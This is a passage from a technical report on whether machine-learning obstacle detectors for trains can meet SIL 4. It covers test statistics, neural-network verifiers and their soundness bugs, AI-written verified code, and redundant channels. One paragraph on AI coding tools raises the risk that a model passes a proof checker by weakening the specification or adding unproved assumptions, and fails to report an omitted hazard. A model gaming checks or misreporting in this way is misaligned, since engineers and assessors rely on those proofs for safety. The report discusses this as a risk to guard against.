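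Most of the evidence thus comes from assuming a normal curve, which the data cannot confirm for scores above the threshold. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that the curve does not describe, such as people in dark coats, and half of this group score above the threshold. The error probability is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the total allowed for SIL 4. Nine out of ten samples of 100 people would include nobody from this group. Braband and Schäbe call the normal-curve example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, and they describe justifying such a model in practice as an open research challenge.

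A more practical proposal, Morikawa and Matsubara's *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), has the same weakness. It takes error limits from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors, and applies them to a network that measures distance. At SIL 3, the measurement must stay within the safe range with a probability of at least 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range has to extend 5.6 standard deviations either side of the mean. In 10,000 test measurements, a developer would expect fewer than one beyond even four standard deviations, so the claim is about a region with no data.

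### Ten frames a second

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every frame were an independent trial and every error were dangerous, a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow an error probability of 10⁻⁸ ÷ 36,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per frame. Butler and Finelli made the same calculation for a flight computer with ten inputs a second and got 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, because their target was a hundred times stricter.

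Successive frames are not independent, though. At 100 km/h a train advances 2.8 metres between frames, so a man 300 metres ahead looks almost the same in both. If the network misses him in one frame, it will probably miss him in the next.

The per-frame limit is too strict in one respect, because missing the man in one frame does no harm if the network detects him in a later frame in time. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, the network would miss him in ten consecutive frames with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰. But if there is one person in 10,000 whom the network cannot recognise in any frame, the probability of missing someone never falls below 10⁻⁴, however many frames the camera takes.

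Correlation between frames also weakens the evidence. A test of 3 × 10⁸ frames without an error covers only 8,300 hours of film. Even if the frames were independent, it would support a failure rate of only 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high for any SIL, although the frame count could be mistaken for evidence of SIL 4.

A better unit is the encounter, which runs from the moment a person comes into view to the last moment at which braking would help. Under Morikawa and Matsubara's formula, the function may fail in a fraction L ÷ D of demands, where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. Suppose a train meets someone on the track once in 1,000 hours. At the SIL 4 limit, the system may miss one person in 100,000, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 encounters without a miss.

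Waiting for them in normal service would again take 3 × 10⁸ hours, but a developer can stage them. Ten test trains running day and night at six tests an hour would finish in about seven months. Butler and Finelli found a similar saving for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their aviation target would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They gave this little weight because flight computers receive inputs continuously and testers also need time to decide whether each answer is right.

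Testing of obstacle detection can be accelerated, so the number of hours is not an absolute barrier. The difficulty is in choosing the encounters. The 300,000 encounters would have to be a fair sample of the people trains will meet, including children, people lying down and people who do not want to be seen. Many encounters with the same few hundred volunteers walking across a test track in June would provide little independent evidence.

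### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has one of the largest records of any system that relies on machine learning. Its analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026). At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, this is 13.5 million hours. For a type of dangerous event that never occurred in all that time, the record supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below

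3.0 ÷ 13,500,000 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This lies in the SIL 2 band. An average speed of 10 miles an hour would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 30 would give 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the assumption about speed does not change the band. To reach the upper limit of SIL 4, Waymo would need about 6 billion miles without the event, 22 times its record. (Per mile, the present bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which resembles a SIL 4 figure only because the unit is different.)

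The result is a statistical bound for the whole car in its traffic. It is not a SIL, and it does not apply to any single network inside the car. It also assumes that the software did not change while the miles were driven. If only the last tenth of the miles came from the current version, the bound for that version would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That finding still holds, because injury crashes happen often enough for analysts to count and compare. A SIL 4 claim concerns events so rare that even Waymo's driving record would probably contain none.

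### Proven in use

IEC 61508 accepts operating experience as evidence for an element not developed to the standard, a route usually called "proven in use". In Annex D, IEC describes the statistical approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, compilers and similar software, a description Ladkin calls "woefully misleading". An operating system keeps a memory of what has happened since it started, so the whole sequence of inputs from start to shutdown counts as one trial, and that sequence will hardly ever recur.

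A network that processes each frame separately is simpler in this respect, because it has no memory between frames. Ladkin's other conditions are harder for it to meet, especially the requirement that inputs in future use have the same distribution as those in the record.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented but realistic example of a temperature sensor. Over a year, a hundred of these sensors run for a total of more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which is more than enough for SIL 1. The supplier then fits new auxiliary chips, with good evidence that they behave like the old ones, and sells the sensor to a plant where extreme heat occurs daily. The new chips are more sensitive to these conditions and sometimes report four errors at once. The software has too little memory to log them all, so it now crashes about once a fortnight.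 The fault had never appeared before because the old plants always shut down and restarted after such extremes.

A network's failure rate can also rise out of the SIL 4 band without any new chips. Suppose a network fails only in fog, once in a million foggy hours. On a line with fog 0.5% of the time, its failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the SIL 4 band. On a line with fog 5% of the time, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3. The network is the same on both lines, and its developers may have designed it for all the conditions on the second.

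Some relevant conditions are harder to notice than fog. Ladkin describes a case in which developers had tried to keep their software from depending on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The record must also contain every failure. This is a serious problem for an obstacle detector, because if it misses a person who then steps off the track in time, the failure may go unrecorded. If observers notice only a fraction d of the failures, a clean record of t hours supports a rate of 3.0 ÷ (d × t) instead of 3.0 ÷ t. With d = 0.1, the SIL 4 test grows from 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ hours. A second sensor could help reveal missed people, but it may also have trouble detecting a person the first camera misses against a dark embankment.

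Morikawa and Matsubara consider "proven in use" one of the least costly routes for a trained component, but a restrictive one. The software and the processor must stay exactly the same, and the record of use must cover a long period, such as a year or more. Developers therefore cannot retrain the network while they collect the evidence or afterwards, even if they learn how to make it safer.

Simulation can produce the required hours quickly, but the failure rate that the formula then gives is for the simulated railway. If 10,000 computers each simulated ten hours of driving per hour, they would complete 3 × 10⁸ hours in about four months. To apply the result to a real railway, the developer must show that situations the simulator omits or represents unrealistically cause dangerous failures less than once in 10⁸ hours. Only real operation can provide direct evidence of that, and it would take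 as long as the test that the simulation was meant to replace. Simulation is more useful for finding faults, since developers can learn where to look from a single simulated person whom the network misses.

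## Proving a network correct, or using AI to write software that can be proved

A test shows what a network does with one image, while a proof can cover every image in a defined set, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers used the B method to prove the software of Paris line 14 correct, and researchers have built tools that attempt something similar for trained networks. AI can also write conventional code together with its proof, so that no machine-learning component runs on the train.

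### What a verifier takes in and returns

A neural network verifier needs the network with its frozen parameters, a region of possible inputs and a property that the output must have. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the task as proving that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C

Here C is the input region, and h(x) is a number, calculated from the network's output, that is positive if the property holds. For an image classifier, h(x) can be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

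The verifier returns a proof that the property holds throughout the region, a counterexample (an input that violates the property) or no answer, usually because time ran out. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can supply false evidence, while an incomplete one sometimes leaves the developer without evidence.

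### Bounds worked out by hand

The toy network that failed to brake for dark coats is small enough to verify by hand. It compares a, the brightness of a patch of the image, with b, the brightness of the surroundings, using h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a). The train brakes if y = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ exceeds 0.3.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. For dark coats against snow, let a lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and b between 0.8 and 1. With the correct parameters, w₁ = w₂ = 1:

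- a − b lies between −0.9 and −0.5, so h₁ is 0.
- b − a lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does h₂.
- y lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

The train therefore brakes for every combination of brightness values in the region. With the faulty parameter w₂ = 0, y is 0 everywhere, so any point in the region is a counterexample. Two tests had reached full branch coverage without revealing this fault. A verifier finds it immediately, but only if someone specifies a property that covers dark coats.

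Intervals can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the developers want to prove that the train does not stop for empty, nearly uniform track, with a and b both between 0.4 and 0.6. Each neuron's output then lies between 0 and 0.2, so the upper bound on y is 0.4, which is above the threshold, and the proof fails. y never exceeds 0.2, because the two neurons cannot both be positive, but the interval method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

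Linear bounds keep it. If z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, then max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 0.1. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ [(a − b)/2 + 0.1] + [(b − a)/2 + 0.1] = 0.2

The brightness values cancel, and the proof succeeds.

Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem into smaller cases. Cutting both input ranges at 0.5 produces four smaller regions, and plain interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 0.2 in each. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating its "on" and "off" cases separately. The leading tools combine these methods, starting with bounds that are quick to compute and splitting only where those bounds are inconclusive.

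Exact solvers treat each neuron as a choice between two linear formulas and search the combinations, of which there can be 2ⁿ for n neurons. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay efficient as networks grow.

### ACAS Xu

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might not fit in the memory of certified avionics. They then explored replacing it with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 neurons and uses five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) to score five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

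The Reluplex algorithm starts with values that may violate some neurons' formulas, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only if repairs keep failing. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons. In a test on eight simple properties, with four hours allowed for each, Reluplex produced an answer for all eight, while the best general-purpose solver produced an answer for three.

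The researchers then checked ten more demanding properties. They proved in 5.4 hours that a network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another property held for 41 networks, but the search timed out on the other four. A third check produced a counterexample, an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

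One property was false for 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The mistake was in the property, even though specialists had written it and the system had only five inputs.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

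### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions concern tiny networks that classify sentences. The winner solved all of these and 91% of the rest.

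| Networks | Parameters | Property | Questions | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings stay in the right class | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right throughout a region | 186 | 100% |
| Wear of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimated remaining life behaves as expected | 62 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Class survives tiny pixel changes | 200 | 62% |
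| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Class survives pixel changes | 45 | 80%, no proofs |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Class survives tiny pixel changes | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Class survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner answered every question about the largest network, though some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change, and it had trouble with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. On the traffic-sign networks, all 36 of its answers were counterexamples, and no verifier proved any property.

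The percentages do not predict how a verifier would do on a new network. The people who propose benchmarks often remove questions that are too easy. In one set they deliberately included questions that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve, and the verifier solved 63% of that set.

The benchmark closest to obstacle detection uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on 52 × 52 pixel images. The task is to prove that the detector still reports the object in at least one box after small changes to the pixels. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 images.

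### Why this does not prove that people are recognised

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. The verifier takes one image with a known correct answer and tries to prove that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. In the transformer benchmark, this amount is 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, allows for camera movement, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a train at 100 km/h covers in less than half a microsecond. A proof limited to such small movements, made for an image of a man 300 metres ahead, would not apply to the next frame or to a different man in different weather.

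Training a network for provable robustness also tends to reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. A network trained for changes of 8/255 reached only 57.2% and 35.5%. Braband and Schäbe's split of the SIL 4 target would allow the algorithm one dangerous error in 20,000 demands. The gap is very large, although the comparison is rough because a railway detector has a different task.

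Even with a proof for every test image, the developer would still need statistics. The images would still be a sample, and the developer would have to show that they represent what trains will encounter.

Some researchers describe the input region with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, this network generates an image of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the distance estimated from the image matches the chosen one. The winning verifier settled 20 of these 21 questions, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Such a proof covers a continuous range of scenes instead of only images close to one photograph. However, it covers only scenes that the second network can generate, so if that network never generates a wheelchair, the proof does not apply to wheelchair users.

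### How a proof can be wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, placed so that the usual search methods would miss them. Three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, reported proofs of properties that these counterexamples violate. Two of them failed because they relied on the same library, which mishandled one type of layer. The library's developers have fixed the bug. But running a second verifier adds little assurance if it shares code with the first, because a bug in that code can produce a common-cause failure.

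At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, counting both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. The winner gave one wrong answer. ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the small transformers, while the winner reported 123. The organisers scored all 200 as correct because nobody had produced a counterexample. In 2023 a different verifier, Marabou, had also claimed 100% on this benchmark, but its results turned out to be unsound. ACT's answers may be right, but the organisers had no way to confirm them.

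Rounding is another source of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. Verifiers usually assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the calculation, and every verifier they tested gave a false assurance about at least some of them.

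They manipulated those networks on purpose. In a network that nobody has manipulated, rounding should mostly matter when the output is very close to the threshold. The bound of 0.2 in the toy example is far enough below 0.3 to leave plenty of room for rounding error. A SIL 4 supplier can also fix the processor, the precision and the order of operations, then verify exactly that calculation. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to need strong assumptions of this kind. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits.

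An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof requires a record of all the cases the verifier went through, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this record can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If the verifier produces this record, a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends this approach because developers then need to prove only the simpler program correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls verifying a mature verifier directly close to infeasible, but describes a first certified proof checker for neural networks. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require checkable proofs eventually, but did not require them in 2026.

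### Networks with a complete specification

ACAS Xu suits verification because its networks are small, have few inputs and replace a table that already contains the right answers. A railway equivalent might be a network that replaces a table of braking distances. For every speed, gradient and brake force in the permitted range, the developers could require that

d ≤ network's answer ≤ 1.1 × d

where d is the distance in the table. The lower limit prevents the train from braking too late, and the upper one prevents it from braking far too early. A proof over the whole range would cover every input the network could receive in service, so the developers would not have to argue that their test data were representative. The proof would be strong evidence for the trained component. The SIL of the braking function would still depend on the speed sensors, the computer, the brakes and the accuracy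 of the table.

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark with similarly broad properties, which are safety conditions that must hold in every state a simple control system can be in. The networks have two to six inputs, and the winner settled all 12 questions, finding counterexamples for half of them.

Complete proofs are available mainly for the networks that a SIL 4 developer needs least, because a reference table or formula good enough to prove a network against could often run on the train itself. Using the network instead would save memory or computing time, which may matter in an aircraft but rarely justifies the extra certification work on a railway. According to CENELEC's draft amendment, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, machine learning is valuable in applications whose requirements can't be fully specified with truth tables and logic.

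### AI as a development tool

An AI model can instead help to write the conventional software and stay in the office. Both IEC 61508 and the railway software standard sort development tools into three classes, according to the harm a faulty tool could do:

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Conventional example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot affect the finished program | Text editor | A model summarises project documents |
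| T2 | Can leave a fault undetected but cannot introduce one | Test coverage tool | A model proposes test cases |
| T3 | Can introduce a fault into the program | Compiler | A model writes the braking program |

The draft amendment confirms that AI can be part of tools in all three classes. Its new guidance covers possible uses and difficulties of AI tools throughout software development. It also covers tools that change over time, such as a language model that a supplier runs in the cloud. Developers should record the versions of the model and its data, if necessary with the vendor's help. They should also consider how to reproduce results years later, for instance by keeping a local copy of the tool, because a railway may need to rebuild its software long after the vendor has withdrawn the model.

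The draft third edition of IEC 61508 also has an annex of requirements on confidence in development tools. The table of contents that IEC circulated in 2025 lists tool classification and plans for qualifying tools.

Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It solved 3,108 questions in VNN-COMP with no recorded wrong answers and came second, ahead of tools that specialists had developed for years. On a railway project, Vibecheck would be a T2 tool, because a bug in it could hide a fault in a network. Its competition record is not enough to rule out such a bug, because many of the questions have no independently known answer.

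### Why a checked proof needs less trust

For a T3 tool, the railway standard requires evidence either that the tool's output meets its specification or that the developers detect failures in the output. A language model can hardly meet the first condition, because nobody can predict what it will write, but developers could meet the second by proving the generated code correct.

In the B method example, the statement to be proved was false without the distance check. The same would be true if a model wrote the code, and a sound checker would reject any supposed proof. The developers therefore don't have to trust the model, only the specification, the checker, the compiler and the processor, and the industry has long experience with most of these.

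The amount of code that must be correct for a proof to be trusted depends on the language. Lean, a language for mathematical proofs and programs, has a small core that checks every proof step. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, relies on a large automatic solver, which makes proofs easier to produce but means more code has to be correct.

### How often AI succeeds

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measures how often language models succeed at vericoding, which means generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

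| Task | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the proofs of existing Dafny programs | 782 | 89% | 97% |
| Write verified programs in Dafny | 157 | 76% | 87% |
| Write verified programs in Rust, using the Verus verifier | About 157 | 31% | 47% |
| Write verified programs in Lean | 4,006 | 38% | 42% |

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that discusses the results in the first row, explains that the models receive a finished program and only have to restore missing hints for the verifier. The best result on this task was about 68% in the original study, so progress has been quick, but success here does not show that a model can write a whole signalling program.

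In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark gives success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Rust and 27% for Lean. He also describes a project to verify the messaging app Signal, which would test the approach on software that people use. The rates in the table come from 2025 models and probably understate what current models can do.

A low success rate is less worrying here than it would be for an obstacle detector, which makes its mistakes while the train is running. If a model fails to prove its program in 73 of 100 attempts, the checker rejects those attempts and none of the 73 programs reaches a train. The developer loses time and money.

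### When the specification is wrong

A program can be proved to satisfy its specification and still cause a collision if the specification omits a hazard. For example, the specification might require that a train's permission to move never extend past the rear of the train ahead, but make no allowance for the train ahead rolling backwards.

Human programmers face this risk too, but they may notice that something is missing because they know how railways work. A model that works until the checker accepts its proof might not report the omission. It could also pass the check by, for example, weakening the specification or adding an unproved assumption. The thesis therefore describes the Dafny task as completing the proof while preserving the intended specification. Developers can guard against both problems by locking the specification and searching automatically for unproved assumptions.

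The risk grows if the same model also translates the requirements from ordinary language into the formal specification. A single misunderstanding could then enter the specification, code, proof and tests, which would all be consistent with one another. CENELEC's separation of roles guards against this when people do the work, and iTeh Standards lists role independence as a topic of the new guidance on AI tools. The same principle suggests having railway engineers write the specification, or at least review it without the model's help. That is substantial work, given that the B models for line 14 ran to more than 110,000 lines.

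If developers control these risks, the program on the train is ordinary code, so the NR mark for machine learning does not apply to it. An assessor can trace its requirements, measure its test coverage and analyse its code. A braking or interlocking function written this way could therefore reach SIL 4 by the established route. The approach would not work for recognising a person on the track, because the proof would need a formal definition of what a person looks like to a camera.

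## Whether several weaker channels can add up to SIL 4

Nobody can formally define what a person looks like to a camera, so a trained obstacle detector will sometimes miss a person. Engineers have long dealt with parts that sometimes fail by installing several. If two channels watch the track and either can brake the train, a person is in danger only when both channels miss them.

### Independent and shared failures

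If the channels fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Two channels that each miss one person in 100 will both miss the same person with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A third such channel lowers this to one in a million. If a train meets someone on the track once in 1,000 hours, the SIL 4 limit allows one miss in 100,000 encounters, so three channels this weak would miss people a tenth as often as the limit allows.

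This works only if the channels have no common cause of failure. Engineers use the beta factor, β, for the share of a channel's failures that affect all channels at once. If each channel fails with probability p, then n channels fail together with a probability of about

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

For channels that each miss one person in 100:

| β | Two channels miss one person in | Three channels miss one person in |
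|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,100 | 91,000 |
| 1% | 5,050 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 925 | 1,000 |

At a β of 1%, adding channels cannot bring the combined miss rate below one in 10,000, because the shared failures remain. With two channels, shared failures outnumber independent ones once β exceeds p, the miss rate of each channel. Better channels therefore need to be more independent. If each misses one person in 10,000, a β of 0.01% doubles the rate at which both fail, compared with fully independent channels.

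Channels developed by separate teams can still fail together, because some people are harder to see than others. Suppose 1% of people are in dark clothing at dusk, and each channel misses half of them but only one in 1,000 of everyone else. Each channel then misses 0.6% of all people. Adding a second channel helps, since both miss only one person in 400, but if their failures were independent, both would miss only one in 28,000.

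### The N+1 rule

Besides a low failure rate, SIL 4 requires elements with a systematic capability of SC 4, and IEC 61508 has a separate rule for combining weaker ones. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, summarises the relevant clauses of Part 2:

- Redundant elements can together claim one level more than the lowest SC among them, if they are sufficiently independent (7.4.3.2).
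- The gain is one level, however many elements there are (7.4.3.3).
- The developer must justify the independence with a common-cause analysis suited to the SIL (7.4.3.4).

The chip maker Microchip's *Rationale* adds that an element may be used in this way only once. A developer therefore cannot combine two pairs of SC 2 elements into two SC 3 subsystems and then claim SC 4 for the whole.

| Redundant elements | Highest claim under the rule |
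|---|---|
| Two at SC 3 | SC 4 |
| Two at SC 2 | SC 3 |
| Two, four or ten at SC 1 | SC 2 |
| Two below SC 1 | None, because the rule starts at SC 1 |

Two different SC 3 programs can thus count as SC 4 if they are independent enough. Thomas and Conrad's estimate suggests that a trained network could reach SC 1 at most. Even if one did, a set of such networks could claim only SC 2.

Adding a network to a conventional SC 3 channel doesn't help either. The network has the lowest SC, at 1, so the rule gives SC 2 for the pair. The developer would do better to claim SC 3 for the conventional channel alone, provided the network cannot stop that channel from braking.

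Hardware redundancy does not remove this limit. In one of Reeve's examples, three parallel elements pass the architectural test for SIL 4, but the lowest systematic capability among them is SC 2. The rule raises this to SC 3, so the subsystem can claim only SIL 3. The channels also need separate chips. Engineers cannot yet guard against all the relevant effects within a single integrated circuit well enough for SIL 4, according to a note in IEC 61508 quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach*.

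### ASIL decomposition in cars

Car engineers work in the opposite direction, by splitting one strict requirement into several. ISO 26262 lets them replace a safety requirement with redundant requirements for sufficiently independent elements, which can each have a lower ASIL. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. It can also become one at ASIL D and one at QM, but then the ASIL D element must provide all the required integrity itself.

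Splitting an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements lowers each by two levels, whereas the IEC rule allows a difference of only one. But comparisons often place ASIL D near SIL 3, so even a successful decomposition would not amount to SIL 4.

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest another use of redundancy, based on how ISO 26262 treats hardware faults. The standard classes three or more independent hardware faults occurring together as a "safe fault" that needs no further measures, and wrong outputs from three or more independent networks could count in the same way. Each network would have its own model, training data and development team, or a different kind of input. This would address only the reliability of the output. Apart from ASIL decomposition, they know of no way to lower the level assigned to a network, so each one might still need the development measures of the original ASIL.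 Their proposal also applies a hardware rule to systematic failures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. By the 1980s, Swedish State Railways was using this method around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled points and signals, and the signals turned red if the results differed. An error in one program could delay trains, but only an error that both programs made on the same input could endanger them.

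In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether such errors are as rare as independence implies, and they reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

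Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests, and all were correct in more than 99%. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. Even if all 27 had failed independently in 1% of tests, the chance of eight or more failing together at least once in a million tests would have been only about one in 5,000.

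Knight and Leveson suspected that people make similar mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem, even when they work alone. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe.

Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, so the result may not apply exactly to professional teams. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

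Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that channels fail independently when the required reliability is very high. Redundancy may make the system safer, but testing a pair of channels directly against the SIL 4 limit takes as many failure-free hours as testing a single channel.

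*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that interest in the method has revived because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. These versions are not necessarily independent, because a model that writes all of them may misread the same sentence of the specification each time.

### Three networks and one camera

Separately trained networks can fail together for similar reasons, especially if they learn from the same images. Jaß and Thomas tried the approach at HTW Berlin with three networks that mark the pixels showing the track the train will take (*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). An obstacle detector needs this information to decide whether an object is in the train's way or beside it.

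The networks had different designs but were trained on the same data and received the same camera image. Jaß and Thomas used 15,519 images from a railway line in Norway and tested the networks on 2,328 of them. They measured quality by the overlap between the predicted and true track areas, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. For the two better networks, the overlap was above 0.98 in more than half of the test images.

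They compared two ways of combining the results. The first chooses the answer from the network with the highest confidence. It chose the best of the three answers for 56.9% of the images and the worst for just over 10%. In a dark tunnel, it chose the answer from a network that had a confidence of 1.0 but had found no track, although the other two had found part of it.

The second method takes a majority vote of the three networks on each pixel. The result was better than the best single network for 32% of the images and better than the second-best for almost 85%. It was worse than all three networks in only 13 images, and then only slightly.

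Jaß and Thomas also use disagreement as a warning. They multiply the confidence of the combined result by the average overlap between the networks' answers, so disagreement lowers the confidence and the train can slow down. The combined confidence matched the actual quality better than any single network's confidence did. However, discarding the results with low confidence raised the average quality of the rest only slightly. The warning also doesn't help with an error that all three networks share.

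The experiment does not measure how often that happens. In one example, all three networks marked a false stretch of track to the left of the real one. The vote removed it only because each network had marked a different set of pixels. The three networks gave badly wrong answers with maximum confidence on 10, 10 and 5 test images. If these errors were independent, there would be only about an 8% chance that two networks made them on even one of the same images. A count of such images would therefore have been informative, but Jaß and Thomas do not give one.

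They acknowledge that most of their test images were simple and that overlap does not directly show which errors are dangerous. They say certification would still require developers to demonstrate basic safety integrity for each network and to better understand how differently the networks behave.

### Six channels on a freight train

The most detailed calculation for a railway is in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), which builds on a companion paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023). Both papers consider an unstaffed freight train running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open lines. Conventional signalling keeps other trains away, so the detector has to find people, fallen trees and vehicles.

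The design uses machine learning only for perception, and conventional SIL 4 software determines when to brake. The detector has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a trained network and the other uses conventional image processing, and each has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train makes an emergency stop unless all three modules report that the track is clear. A dangerous failure therefore requires all six channels to miss the same obstacle.

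The calculation starts from three assumptions:

- Each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04. Published results suggested that neither type of channel could yet get below 0.02.
- The train encounters an obstacle or degraded camera images twice in 24 hours.
- All channels make their errors independently.

The hazard rate then follows in three steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
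|---|---|---|
| Both channels of a module miss an obstacle | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Hazard rate with one module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Hazard rate with three modules | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The companion paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, a figure the later report corrects. Peleska and colleagues set the limit at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the highest rate SIL 3 allows, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. The calculated rate is low enough even for SIL 4, though which SIL obstacle detection needs is a separate question. Two modules would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the SIL 3 limit.

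The drawback is unnecessary stops, because a false alarm in any of the six channels stops the train. If each channel independently raised a false alarm 1% of the time when the track was clear, the train would stop in about 6% of those situations. Peleska and colleagues therefore suggest that two agreeing modules out of three could be enough once the channels improve. By the same arithmetic, each channel would then have to miss no more than 2.5% of obstacles instead of 4%.

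The figure of 0.04 is also an assumption, and they propose a way to measure it. They first group images that the network processes in the same way into classes, then draw random test images until every known class has appeared. The more images they draw without finding a new class, the less likely they are to have overlooked one. They tried the class analysis on handwritten digits because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed in 2023.

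### How much independence the result needs

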